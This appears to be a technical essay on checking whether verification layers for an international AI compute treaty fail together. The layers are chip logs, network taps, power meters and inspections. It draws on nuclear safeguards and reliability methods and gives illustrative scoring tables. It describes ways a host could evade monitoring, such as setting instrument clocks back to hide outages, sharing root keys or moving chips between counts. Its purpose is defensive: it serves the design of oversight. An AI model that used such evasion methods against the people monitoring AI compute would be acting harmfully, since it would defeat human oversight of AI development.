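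The evidence also goes out of date. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that governments could be strongly motivated to tamper with the hardware, since secret violations might bring large military or economic advantages. It proposes routine audits. The assessor should at least repeat the questions after every change of firmware, supplier or key holder.

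### Separate roots and their costs

Giving each layer its own root helps only to the extent that the host would find it hard to compromise both. Suppose the host has a 10 percent chance of compromising any one root. A layer misses every violation if its root is compromised and 7 percent of violations if its root is sound, with a β′ of 0.05 for the remaining shared causes.

| Arrangement | Both layers miss |
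|---|---|
| One root for both layers | 10.7% |
| Two roots, with a 50 percent chance that a host that compromises one also compromises the other | 6.4% |
| Two roots that the host must compromise independently | 2.9% |

The middle row might describe two companies in the host's own country. Hiring a second domestic vendor removes less than half of the risk, while hiring one beyond the host's reach removes nearly three-quarters. The percentages are invented, but a verifier who can vary only one thing between key holders should probably vary the government rather than the brand.

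Aarne and Petrie propose a similar design. A processor attached to each AI chip would check whether the chip's use follows agreed rules, and an enclosure would protect against tampering. If two blocs of countries could not agree on one processor, each could design and make its own. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside the blocs could also trust the system if they trusted the blocs not to collude.

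The two blocs would still have to share the mechanism that compares the two processors' outputs. An attacker who could tamper with it might defeat both processors, so it needs an enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. That may work, but an assessor should treat the comparison mechanism as a shared element until somebody has tested the nested enclosures.

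Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that redundancy might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost. They guess that a 5 percent cost increase could be acceptable if regulations required it, and 20 percent if the project had high-level support. If those guesses are right, two processors would need more political backing than one.

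Time could be a greater obstacle than money. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in security hardware of this kind would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. Devices added to existing chips would be faster to deploy but easier for an attacker to disconnect.

Using several vendors also makes the verifier's job harder. *TrustMee* (2026) notes that Intel, Arm and AMD each have their own form of attestation. A verifier that wants separate roots must maintain separate software for each kind of report. If it uses one program for all of them to save money, that program becomes a shared element.

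Some evidence does not depend on the vendor's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a chip from small differences in how long it takes to reach its memory. This could be a useful check on a vendor's certificates, since stealing the root key would not change the timing. But it can only help show which chip is present, not whether the chip's usage log is true.

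### Signing by several parties

For firmware, an agreement could keep one root but require several parties to sign. In Petrie and Aarne's design, devices accept an update only if enough stakeholders named in advance have approved it. The number required matters. Suppose signers act independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10 percent chance of refusing a legitimate update.

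| Signatures required | Corrupt signers can approve a false update | Refusals block a legitimate update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against false firmware, but legitimate updates fail more than a quarter of the time. Some of those updates would repair security weaknesses, so their failure could leave every device exposed. Requiring two of the three signatures blocks false firmware better than a single signer does, and fewer legitimate updates fail. However, if two of the three signers answer to the host's government, that government can approve any firmware it likes.

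Aarne and Petrie consider having approved rules expire so that no device continues to run old ones. The rules could be extended when the approvers disagree, and there would be a set of basic rules to fall back on. An assessor would have to examine the fallback as carefully as the normal procedure, since a host could provoke a disagreement to reach it. They also note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. One corrupt approval might remove the need for several signatures in future, so inspectors should check the current rules on the device instead of relying on the original agreement.

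For chips already in use, Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to transfer the authority to approve firmware from the maker to the verifier. This requires no new hardware and would prevent the host from using the maker to approve false firmware. It would also give the verifier power over machines the host needs, including the power to install software that spies on them or stops them. A host is unlikely to accept that unless its own signature is also required. Neither side could then change the firmware alone, but either could block a repair.

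## Questions about host-controlled instruments, common declarations, inspectors and sites

A genuine signature does not show that an instrument measured the right thing. If the host's electricians run a second cable around a power meter, the meter will sign a reading that is too low. An assessor therefore also needs questions about the instruments themselves, the list of sites where the verifier installed them, and the people who look after them.

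### What instruments need from the host

A power meter and a network tap are both in the host's building, although they look like a diverse pair. The host will probably want its own staff to fit the meter to a supply cable and the tap to a data cable. Afterwards, both instruments need electricity, a link to the verifier, and repairs when parts fail. If one host technician does all this work, two layers with no parts in common both depend on that person.

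In *Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014), the IAEA tells states that nuclear inspectors may likewise need the plant's electricity, certified electricians, ladders and forklifts. A plant may also forbid even trained inspectors to do work that could electrocute them or affect other systems. A similar ban in a data centre could easily cover fitting a power meter.

A host that controls an instrument could silence it or make it give false readings. Silence is easier to notice, so a checklist should treat false readings more severely, provided that the verifier acts on gaps in the readings.

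A host that controls the clock can hide a gap in the records. Suppose a meter and a tap both take the time from the host's computers. At two o'clock the host cuts both off for an hour, then sets the time back to two before reconnecting them. The two records show no gap and agree with each other. The host can then run the clock slightly fast until it shows the correct time again. This trick would fail if each instrument had its own sealed clock, or if the verifier regularly sent random numbers that the instruments had to sign and return at once.

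Cameras need light and a clear view. In one case in the 2014 guide, a tool box blocked a camera's view of nuclear material and was large enough to hold some of it. The inspectors had to re-establish the inventory, and the operator switched to smaller tool boxes. This required no tampering with the camera, and a second camera from another manufacturer would not have helped if the box had blocked its view too.

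### Rules from nuclear inspections

The IAEA has long had to rely on instruments inside plants that belong to the states it inspects. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, explain that the IAEA's security reviews assume an adversary who operates the plant and has the host nation's support. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, add that this adversary knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. The adversary can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on, make exact counterfeits of damaged enclosures, and reach every cable outside them.

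Against such an adversary, inspectors must protect readings from the sensor to the point where a device signs them. Tolk and colleagues require tamper-indicating enclosures, which show whether anyone has opened them, around sensors, cables that carry unsigned data, stored keys and other critical parts. In one plant, the designers had put the electronics far from the sensors and left the cables unprotected. Protecting the cables later took several hundred metres of special conduit, which cost much more than it would have during construction. Signing the data close to the sensors would have avoided much of this expense.

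Once a device has signed the data, the host can carry it. In at least one installation, signed data crosses the host country's network and is stored on its computers. A shared data link therefore lets the host interrupt both layers that use it, but not falsify their data.

Tolk and colleagues say inspectors must seal equipment during shipment, storage and installation whenever an unauthorized person might reach it, and that an ordinary locked cabinet is not enough. If a verifier stored a data centre's meters and taps in the host's warehouse, the host could compromise both layers in one night.

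Inspectors sometimes share an instrument with the plant's operator, because this can save money and reduce their radiation exposure. Tolk and Zendel describe strict conditions for sharing. The IAEA seals the instrument, the operator can reach it only with an inspector present, and the IAEA approves and installs every software patch. Operators often ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. The reply is that such trust would often let them alter the equipment or the data.

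The operator should also declare its own figures before seeing the shared readings, because it could otherwise exploit the error in any measurement. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts and the verifier's meter reads 2 percent low. An operator that sees the reading first can declare 98 megawatts and hide the other two, enough for 2,000 chips at a kilowatt each. If it also sees the tap's data, it can look for a declaration that fits both, and two layers with unrelated errors may miss the same chips.

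When an operator's instruments don't meet these conditions, Tolk and Zendel would still let the IAEA use the data to check for consistency. A verifier could treat a data centre's own power meters the same way, using their readings to find contradictions but not counting the meters as a verification layer.

*An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device that makes data from an operator's sensors more useful to inspectors. It sits as close as possible to the sensor and sends inspectors a secure copy of every byte, without interfering with the plant. Engineers tested it at the Springfields nuclear site in the UK. The device would reveal changes the operator made to the data after it was copied, but if someone had tampered with the sensor, it would copy the false readings.

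The IAEA already has something close to an override rule. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) states that if someone has compromised a component critical to an instrument's security, inspectors cannot authenticate its information or use it for independent measurements. Good calibration or well-trained staff do not make up for a compromised component.

In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA required a dual system to have two devices on each route by which someone could remove material, with no common way of failing or of being tampered with. Two different types of seal would qualify, as would seals and cameras together. The 2022 edition keeps dual measures but drops this wording. The 2001 definition gives no partial credit, which suits known shared elements, but it offers no way to estimate the effect of shared elements that nobody has found. In *Redundant and independent containment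 and surveillance systems*, Drayer, Sonnier and colleagues discuss how dual systems reduce the need to remeasure material that inspectors can hardly reach.

These rules are a better source of questions than the pump and valve checklists because they are designed for a hostile operator, but they don't prove that the instruments are secure. Tolk and Zendel write that, without adequate authentication, the only valid answer to whether anyone has tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment is "I don't know". Even with adequate authentication, finding no tampering could mean that nobody tried or that somebody succeeded undetected.

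The following questions are illustrative and as untested as those on keys and vendors.

| Question | Answer that earns full credit | Evidence to request | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the sensors and unsigned data of each layer? | Only the verifier, from manufacture to removal | Seal and shipping records; an attempt by a red team to defeat a spare instrument | Override rule |
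| Who installs, calibrates and updates the instruments? | The verifier's staff, with a different team for each layer | Work records; a test with a known electrical load and known data traffic | Override rule if the host's staff can work on both layers unwatched; otherwise score |
| Where do the instruments get the time? | Each layer has its own sealed clock | Comparisons with the verifier's clock at unpredictable times | Override rule if the host can set both clocks |
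| What happens if power, light or the data link fails? | Each layer has a backup, and any gap leads to a prompt inspection | Outage records; a staged failure | Score if the verifier acts on gaps; otherwise override rule |
| When does the host see the readings? | After it has made its declaration, if at all | Encryption settings and access records | Score |

### Correct declarations and complete ones

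A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A host that owns ten data centres and describes nine of them accurately has made a correct but incomplete declaration. Inspectors could visit all nine, count every chip and find no error.

The nuclear inspectors learned this distinction from experience. According to the 2022 glossary, they focused mainly on declared plants until they discovered undeclared material at undeclared locations in some states that had agreed to full inspections. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to better check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to a model for additional agreements with states in 1997. The agency now has separate objectives for detecting material missing from declared sites, undeclared production at those sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the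 state.

Checks that start from the same list will all miss whatever the list omits. Nuclear inspectors, for example, verify a plant's inventory against an itemized list that the operator has prepared. In their own estimate of missing material, they use the operator's declared amount for any category in which they have measured nothing, so that part of the estimate cannot differ from the declaration.

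The technical layers for AI have the same weakness. The taps in Baker and colleagues' proposal compare the traffic between chips with the declared uses, and the sensor layer checks whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a known site could have done. If the chips' own logs also agree, the verifier has good evidence about that site but none about sites that aren't on the list.

The assessor should therefore ask whether each layer could reveal an undeclared chip or site. The answers below cover only each layer's main source of evidence.

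| Source of evidence | Extra chips at a declared site | An undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from AI chips | No, if the extra chips send no logs | No |
| Network taps | Only if the extra chips use a tapped cable | No |
| Power meters | Yes, if they cover every supply to the site | No |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if someone who knows comes forward | Yes, on the same condition |
| Interviews | Yes, if inspectors reach someone who knows | Yes, but hardly if they choose names from the declared sites' staff lists |
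| National intelligence | Possibly | Possibly |

Baker and colleagues' definition requires a full layer to have its own mechanism for finding hidden data centres. A designer might meet this requirement by adding the same register of chips to the log, tap and meter layers. The three layers would still check declared sites in different ways, but they would all use the same method to find undeclared ones. If the host could keep chips out of the register, all three layers would miss those chips.

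Suppose each of these layers independently misses 10 percent of violations at declared sites and every violation elsewhere, and 20 percent of violations take place elsewhere. All three miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.2008

of all violations. A fourth layer of the same kind would lower this only to 0.2001. A much weaker one that found 30 percent of the violations at undeclared sites, and none at declared sites, would lower it to 0.141. If the host moved every violation to undeclared sites, the first four layers would miss them all, while the combination with the weaker layer would miss 70 percent.

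Checking that a host's declaration is complete requires information that the host did not supply. The IAEA matches reported shipments of nuclear material with reported receipts. A verifier could similarly compare chip makers' sales with the host's declaration. If the makers had sold the host 50,000 chips and it declared 46,000, it would have to explain the other 4,000. This works only if the host cannot control the makers' records, and it would miss smuggled chips.

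Extra chips at a declared site are easier to find if inspectors arrive early. According to the IAEA's guide, inspectors study a plant's design before builders cover parts of it with walls and floors, then compare the drawings with the building. Under the older reporting rule, states sent preliminary designs 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current rule requires early design information as soon as a state decides to build or authorizes construction. An early visit to a data centre would let inspectors trace every power supply and data cable. Otherwise, a hidden room with its own power supply and network could go undetected by both the meters and the taps.

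Even correct counts at every site can give a false total. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. A host that had moved 1,000 chips to a secret site could fill the empty racks with chips from a second declared site, then return them before inspectors visited that site. Inspectors would find the shortage if they counted both sites on the same day or recorded each chip's identity.

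| Question | Answer that earns full credit | Evidence to request | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does each layer look for undeclared sites? | Each has its own method, and none starts from the host's list | A trial in which the verifier withholds a known site from the search teams | Override rule, for violations at undeclared sites |
| Who keeps the register of chips? | The verifier, using records from makers and carriers that the host cannot alter | Sales, shipping and disposal records; serial numbers | Override rule if several layers rely on a register that the host can falsify |
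| Could one hidden room escape both layers? | No; inspectors have traced every power supply and data cable | Construction drawings; photographs from before the walls and floors were closed | Override rule |
| Do the verifier's estimates use the host's figures? | No, or only for a small and stated share | Worksheets that give the source of each figure | Score |
| Could the host move chips between counts? | No; inspectors count all sites at once or identify every chip | Dates of counts; lists of chip identities | Score |

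Two layers may be nearly independent at declared sites and completely dependent at undeclared ones. The assessor should therefore estimate β separately for each type of site and apply the override rule only to undeclared sites, so that the first question does not lower the score for declared ones.

### Staff headings that reverse their meaning

Both the Unified Partial Method (UPM) and the IEC 61508 form give credit for strict access control, because fewer people can damage the equipment. In verification, the benefit depends on who controls access. Locking a cabinet so that only the verifier can open it protects the evidence, but the host may be hiding a violation in a hall that only it can open.

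Other headings can reverse in the same way. UPM gives a better score when people understand a system well, but Tolk and Zendel warn that inspection measures may be easier to defeat if the operator knows exactly how the equipment performs. UPM also gives a better score for dedicated, well-trained staff, but a small, disciplined team that runs a data centre safely might also keep a secret. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of the host's accomplices.

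An assessor can deal with these reversals by naming the party in every question. "Is access to the instruments restricted?" should become "Can the verifier enter whenever it needs to, and can it keep the host out of its equipment?" The training question should cover the verifier's staff. Points should depend on the host's competence only where its mistakes could damage the instruments.

### Inspectors, escorts and software

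Under the standard nuclear agreement, the IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends there, although repeated refusals that impede inspections may go before the IAEA's governing board. If a verification regime for AI copied this rule and used the same specialists for taps and meters, one objection could weaken both layers.

The state may also send representatives with the inspectors, as long as this doesn't cause delays. The 2014 guide recommends opening meetings and gives examples of operators that brief their staff before an inspection. This preparation helps when inspectors need a crane or an electrician. But if inspectors plan to interview employees, a briefing gives the employees time to agree on a story. An escort can also warn the next building that inspectors are coming. So different people should escort inspectors to interviews and to equipment checks, and no escort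 should attend the interviews.

Most site training covers things inspectors need to know, such as alarms and exits, and does not make the layers more dependent. Training in what a violation looks like can. If every inspector took the same course and it omitted one way of hiding a training run, they could all miss a run hidden that way. A different course for each layer would help, though the experiments with separately written programs suggest that the layers would still not be independent.

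Shared analysis software can have a more direct effect. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA describes programs that select camera images for review only if something moved within a region the inspector marked. These programs save a great deal of time, but inspectors will not see movement outside that region. If one program screened both power readings and network traffic and discarded both sets of data from the same night as routine, both layers would miss whatever happened that night. An assessor who can describe how someone might cause this, for example by changing one setting, should apply the override rule.

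But complete separation would waste information. If chips draw full power while the taps show little traffic, the mismatch may need an explanation, and analysts who saw only one of the records would miss it. Each layer's analysts could first reach their own conclusions with their own software, then compare the records.

### One event that silences every layer

A power cut can hide computing only if the instruments stop while the chips keep running, so the assessor should find out whether the host can switch off the instruments without switching off the chips.

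How much a gap matters also depends on its length. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for several months. A six-hour gap would hide less than 0.3 percent of a three-month training run, but it might be long enough to remove chips or tamper with a meter.

An inspection after the gap can recover only some of what the verifier missed. The IAEA does not take a broken seal as proof that someone has removed material, so it measures the material again. Inspectors at a data centre can recount the chips, but they cannot tell from the count what the chips computed during the gap. Buried spent nuclear fuel presents a similar problem. Finch and colleagues note that inspectors cannot verify the fuel again once it is underground, so continuous records beforehand are essential.

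Denied or delayed access can affect interviews, equipment checks and chip counts at once. Under the additional nuclear agreements, inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. A host might need only minutes to stop a program and delete its files, and this would not leave the physical traces that nuclear work can leave on surfaces. Notice periods borrowed from nuclear inspections could therefore be too long, unless sealed instruments keep recording throughout.

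Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This would stop a host from gaining by refusing all access, but it would be harsh to treat every fault as a violation too. With 40 sites and three accidental gaps a year at each, the verifier would face 120 gaps a year. A sensible rule would require a prompt visit after each gap and reserve accusations for refusals and suspicious patterns.

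| Question | Answer that earns full credit | Evidence to request | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the same inspectors serve several layers? | No; each layer has its own team, and the host cannot veto enough people to disable either | Staff lists; records of refused inspectors | Score, unless one person can suppress evidence from both layers |
| Who escorts the inspectors? | Different escorts for each layer, and none at interviews | Visit records; private reports from inspectors | Score |
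| Do the layers share training or analysis software? | Each has its own course and program, and analysts compare results afterwards | Course material; a test in which each program analyses the same staged violation | Score for training; override rule for software if one fault or setting hides evidence from both |
| Can the host stop the instruments while the chips run? | No; each layer has backup power that the host cannot reach | Wiring drawings; a staged power cut | Override rule if the verifier would accept the gap; otherwise score |
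| Can the host keep every layer out at once? | No; sealed instruments keep recording, and a refusal counts as a violation | The text of the agreement; timed practice visits | Override rule if a refusal has no consequence; otherwise score |

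## A rewritten checklist applied to three layers

An assessor can combine the questions about keys, vendors, instruments, declarations and inspectors into one form and try it on an imaginary data centre. The form below is only an illustration. No data support its weights or limits, and nobody has used it on a real system.

### The form

The assessor answers each question for one pair of layers at a time. An override applies if the condition in the third column holds and the assessor can describe, step by step, how the host would use the shared element to hide the same violation from both layers.

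| Topic | Question | Override if | Scored otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Can one party sign for both layers? | Yes | No |
| Root key | Does one root key stand behind both? | Yes | No |
| Firmware | Can one party issue firmware for both? | Yes | No |
| Reference values | Do both get them from one source? | Yes, and the verifier cannot reproduce them | No |
| Withdrawn certificates | Does one service report them for both? | Never | Yes |
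| Suppliers | Do the parts that sign, store or check evidence share a design, factory or software library? | One compromise would affect both | Yes |
| Access | Can the host reach sensors or unsigned data in both? | Yes | No |
| Maintenance | Do the same people install, calibrate or update both? | They are the host's staff and work unwatched | Yes |
| Clocks | Do both get the time from one source? | The host can set it | Yes |
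| Gaps | Can the host interrupt both while the chips run? | The verifier would accept the gap | Yes |
| Early sight | Does the host see the readings before it makes its declaration? | Never | Yes |
| Undeclared sites | Do both start from the host's list of sites? | Yes, for undeclared sites | No |
| Chip register | Do both rely on a register that the host can falsify? | Yes, for undeclared sites | No |
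| Hidden rooms | Could one hidden room escape both? | Yes | No |
| Host's figures | Do both compare their evidence with the host's own figures? | Never | Yes |
| Moved chips | Could the host move chips between counts without either noticing? | Never | Yes |
| Inspectors | Do the same people collect or analyse evidence for both? | One person can suppress evidence from both | Yes |
| Escorts | Do the same people escort inspectors for both? | Never | Yes |
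| Training and software | Do both use the same course or analysis program? | One software fault or setting hides evidence from both | Yes |
| Refusals | Can the host keep both out at once? | A refusal has no consequence | Yes |

A scored question gets 2 points if the layers have nothing relevant in common, 8 if they are partly linked or a safeguard protects what they share, and 32 if they share something that no safeguard protects. The assessor leaves out questions that do not apply to the pair. The average of the remaining scores, read as a percentage, is β′, the dependence that remains if every overriding element is sound.

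The limits are based on earlier work. The lower limit, 2 percent, is roughly the β of the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the upper limit, 32 percent, is close to that of the Unified Partial Method (UPM). Each step multiplies the points by four, much as in UPM. All scored questions have the same weight because there is no evidence for any other choice.

If an override applies, β = s + (1−s)β′, where s is the share of misses that come through the shared element. s is 1 unless evidence supports a lower value. A question that has triggered an override gets 2 points so that β′ does not count the same problem twice.

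### Scoring the three pairs

Suppose the violation is an undeclared training run, and the data centre has these three layers:

- **Chips:** each AI chip records its own work and signs the record.
- **Taps:** network switches copy traffic between the chips and sign the copies. The chip company also makes the switches, and it is based in the host's country. The host's technicians power and maintain them.
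- **Inspections:** inspectors visit the declared halls, count the chips and connect portable analysers to a random selection of machines to see what is running. Between visits, the analysers stay in the technicians' storeroom.

None of these is a full layer as Baker and colleagues define it, because none has its own way of finding undeclared sites. The arrangement is still plausible, since the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also provides for continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters.

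In the table, "clear" means that no override applies, and a dash means that the question does not apply to the pair.

| Topic | Chips and taps | Chips and inspections | Taps and inspections | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Override | Clear | Clear | The chip company can sign for chips and taps |
| Root key | Override | Clear | Clear | Both lead back to the company's root |
| Firmware | Override | Clear | Clear | The company issues both |
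| Reference values | Override | Clear | Clear | The company publishes both |
| Access | Clear | Clear | Override | Technicians can alter the taps and the stored analysers; chips sign their records internally |
| Hidden rooms | Clear | Clear | Clear | Inspectors traced the power supplies and data cables during construction |
| Undeclared sites | Override | Override | Override | All three layers start from the host's list |
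| Chip register | Override | Override | Override | The host keeps the register |
| Withdrawn certificates | 32 | – | – | One company service covers chips and taps |
| Suppliers | 32 | 2 | 2 | Chips and taps share a processor design; the analysers do not |
| Maintenance | 32 | 8 | 2 (override) | Technicians handle all three, but inspectors calibrate the analysers |
| Clocks | 8 | 2 | 2 | Taps use the host's clock; chips answer timed challenges; inspectors bring their own clocks |
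| Gaps | 8 | 2 | 2 | Chips and taps share a data link, but inspectors visit after every gap |
| Early sight | 8 | 2 | 8 | The host can read only the taps' data in advance |
| Host's figures | 32 | 32 | 32 | All three compare their evidence with the declared work |
| Moved chips | 2 | 2 | 8 | Signed records identify every chip; inspectors check only a sample of serial numbers |
| Inspectors | 32 | 2 | 8 | One team analyses chip and tap records; inspectors work separately but also examine the taps |
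| Escorts | – | – | 8 | Escorts and tap technicians belong to the same department |
| Training and software | 8 | 8 | 8 | One course for everyone, but separate programs |
| Refusals | 2 | 2 | 8 | The host could delay a visit while it "repairs" the taps, though a refusal counts as a violation |
| **β′** | **0.178** | **0.062** | **0.080** | Average of the points |
| **β at declared sites** | **1** | **0.062** | **1** | s = 1 where an override applies |
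| **β at undeclared sites** | **1** | **1** | **1** | |

The technicians maintain the taps and install the chips, yet Maintenance does not trigger an override for that pair. They could route a cable around a tap, but they could not change a record that a chip signs internally. The step-by-step test therefore fails, and the question gets 32 points instead of an override.

At declared sites, the verifier can count the chips and the inspections as two layers. It can't count on the taps as a third, because the host might blind them along with the chips through the company, or along with the inspections through its technicians.

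### The same pairs on UPM's table

UPM's criteria are for redundant plant equipment, so applying them here also takes some imagination. An assessor who looked for the usual accidental causes might choose these categories:

| Sub-factor | Chips and taps | Chips and inspections | Taps and inspections | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | C (100) | D (25) | D (25) | Chips and taps measure different things but have one maker; inspections are a different method altogether |
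| Separation | C (140) | D (35) | D (35) | Chips and taps are in separate cabinets in one hall; inspectors take their evidence away |
| Understanding | A (1,750) | A (1,750) | A (1,750) | Any system with software gets an A |
| Analysis | C (100) | C (100) | C (100) | Engineers have studied dependent failures, but only accidental ones |
| Operator interaction | C (175) | C (175) | B (720) | Procedures are good, but people handle the taps and analysers often |
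| Safety culture | C (90) | C (90) | C (90) | Staff are trained, but not on a simulator |
| Environmental control | D (25) | D (25) | D (25) | The halls are cool, clean and locked |
| Environmental testing | D (15) | D (15) | D (15) | Makers tested the equipment for heat, damp and interference |
| Total | 2,395 | 2,215 | 2,760 | |
| **β** | **0.048** | **0.044** | **0.055** | Total divided by 50,000 |

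UPM gives nearly the same β for all three pairs. If each layer missed one violation in ten, both layers in any pair would miss about 1.4 percent of violations. With the rewritten checklist, that figure is 1.5 percent for the chips and inspections, but 10 percent for the other two pairs. Even 10 percent is too low if the host can reliably use a route that evades both layers.

Zitrou reports the criticism that UPM is inflexible because its possible results vary less than the systems it describes. Here, the automatic A for software accounts for 63 to 79 percent of each total and hides most of the variation. An assessor who ignored that rule and gave understanding a C would get a β between 0.011 and 0.022, which would be even more reassuring but no better supported.

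For the chips and taps, the important difference is the question about who can sign. UPM gives credit for two devices that measure different things in separate cabinets, and nothing on its form would lead the assessor to the company behind both. The assessor would also find that company through the questions about the root key, firmware and reference values, so β would still be 1 if one of the four questions were missing.

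The question about access changes the result for the taps and inspections. The locked halls earn a D for environmental control, the second-best grade, even though the host's technicians hold the keys.

At undeclared sites, the difference comes from the questions about the host's list and its chip register. UPM has no sub-factor for the kind of site, so it gives declared and undeclared sites the same β.

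Without any overrides, the rewritten form would give 0.178, 0.062 and 0.080. These values are higher than UPM's, but every pair would still appear to offer substantial protection.

### How much the answers depend on the assessor

Suppose a second analyst disagrees by one grade on a single question about the chips and inspections. Deciding that the comparison with the host's figures has a safeguard would cut its points from 32 to 8 and lower β from 0.062 to 0.038. Giving the use of one training course for everyone 32 points instead of 8 would raise β to 0.086. An analyst one grade more lenient on every question would get a β of 0.026, and one who was one grade stricter throughout would get 0.152.

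The weight of the declaration is just as debatable. Shorthill and colleagues leave less to judgement when they grade input similarity. They give programs with a single input source the worst grade, no matter how different they are.

By analogy, two layers that check their evidence against the same declaration would also get the worst grade. β for the chips and inspections would be 0.102 if the question about the host's figures had the 24 percent weight that input similarity has on the software form, and 0.033 if the assessor dropped the question.

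None of this affects the other two pairs as long as s is 1. Their results depend on whether the assessor believes the shared route would work. An assessor with good evidence that only one miss in ten would come through that route could set s at 0.1.

| Pair | Main result | One grade on one question | One grade on every question | Weight of host's figures from 0 to 24% | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
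| Chips and taps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Chips and inspections | 0.062 | 0.038–0.086 | 0.026–0.152 | 0.033–0.102 | No override |
| Taps and inspections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

A fair summary would give the chips and inspections a β of about 0.03 to 0.15. It would count each of the other pairs as one layer unless somebody produces evidence about the shared routes, in which case β could be as low as about 0.2. The chips and inspections have the lowest β under all of these changes, so their ranking is much more certain than their score.

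On UPM's table, a one-category disagreement could put β for the taps and inspections anywhere from 0.029 to 0.101. Even the upper end of that range is far from 1, so an assessor who tested only the grades would wrongly conclude that the result was safe.

### Which design change helps most

If the verifier only adds a second root key, with its own certificate chain, to the taps, three of the four overrides remain and β is still 1. To lower β, the verifier has to move all four functions to a party that the host cannot compel.

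To compare the design changes, suppose that the host has a 30 percent chance of getting the company to falsify the chip and tap records. Suppose it also has a separate 30 percent chance of altering the taps and analysers undetected. Each layer otherwise misses 7 percent of violations, with a β′ of 0.08 for the remaining shared causes. At declared sites, the results are:

| Design change | β, chips and taps | β, taps and inspections | All three layers miss |
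|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 12.2% |
| Second certificate chain for the taps | 1 | 1 | 12.2% |
| Taps from a company that the host cannot compel, with their own root, firmware and reference values | 0.12 | 1 | 2.5% |
| The same taps, but the inspectorate owns, powers and maintains them | 1 | 0.075 | 2.5% |
| Taps that the inspectorate builds, signs for, powers and maintains | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.6% |

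No single element connects all three layers, but a host that succeeds with both routes blinds all of them. This happens 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and accounts for most of the 12.2 percent in the first row. A verifier who looked only for an element common to all three layers would miss this combination.

With these figures, changing the maker and changing the owner are equally useful, and doing both is better than doing one. The inspectorate should have a separate team maintain the taps, because if the inspectors who visit the halls also maintained them, β for that pair would be 0.10 instead of 0.075.

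The last row describes a device that does not exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) may be the nearest published proposal. It outlines a "Secure Gateway Device" that both sides could trust. The device would use network taps to record traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. An undeclared training run could take place entirely inside the building, so the device would record less of it than taps between the chips would, but one outside link should be easier to guard than thousands of internal cables.

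Better taps don't help detect violations at undeclared sites. Suppose 20 percent of violations happen at these sites and all three layers currently miss them. Using the inspectorate's own taps would lower the overall chance of a miss from 30 to 20 percent. If inspectors instead used chip makers' sales records to search for undeclared sites, and found 30 percent of the violations there, the overall chance would fall to 24 percent. The search is the better choice if undeclared sites account for more than about 28 percent of violations.

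β cannot show the benefit of the search. The chips still miss every violation at an undeclared site, so everything that the inspectors miss there is a shared miss, and β for the inspections stays at 1. The probability that both layers miss nevertheless falls from 100 to 70 percent. Anyone comparing designs should therefore report the probability of a joint miss as well as β.

If the verifier can make none of these changes, the hardware may have to be powered off. The draft treaty requires this where its technical body judges that verification is insufficient, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that the hardware stays off. Checking that a hall draws almost no power is much easier than checking what its chips compute, but the owner loses all use of the chips.

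### Calibrating the form before a treaty

Nobody seems to have published results from a trial of two verification layers on the same data centre. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers working on the technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy and that a treaty to pause training today would probably require data centres to shut down. The post matches what Baker and colleagues say about the technical layers.

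Inspections could start sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspections as deployable now, though they need a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI in which the highest level is judged not yet feasible. That level combines short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. A trial could therefore begin with ordinary visits and whatever chip records exist.

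A volunteer company could stage undeclared runs without telling the inspectors or the people reading the chip records, but such a trial would measure β′ poorly. If each layer misses one violation in ten, the chips would miss about 50 of 500 staged runs. The inspectors would miss 7 or 8 of those 50 if β were 0.062 and about 11 if it were 0.152, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

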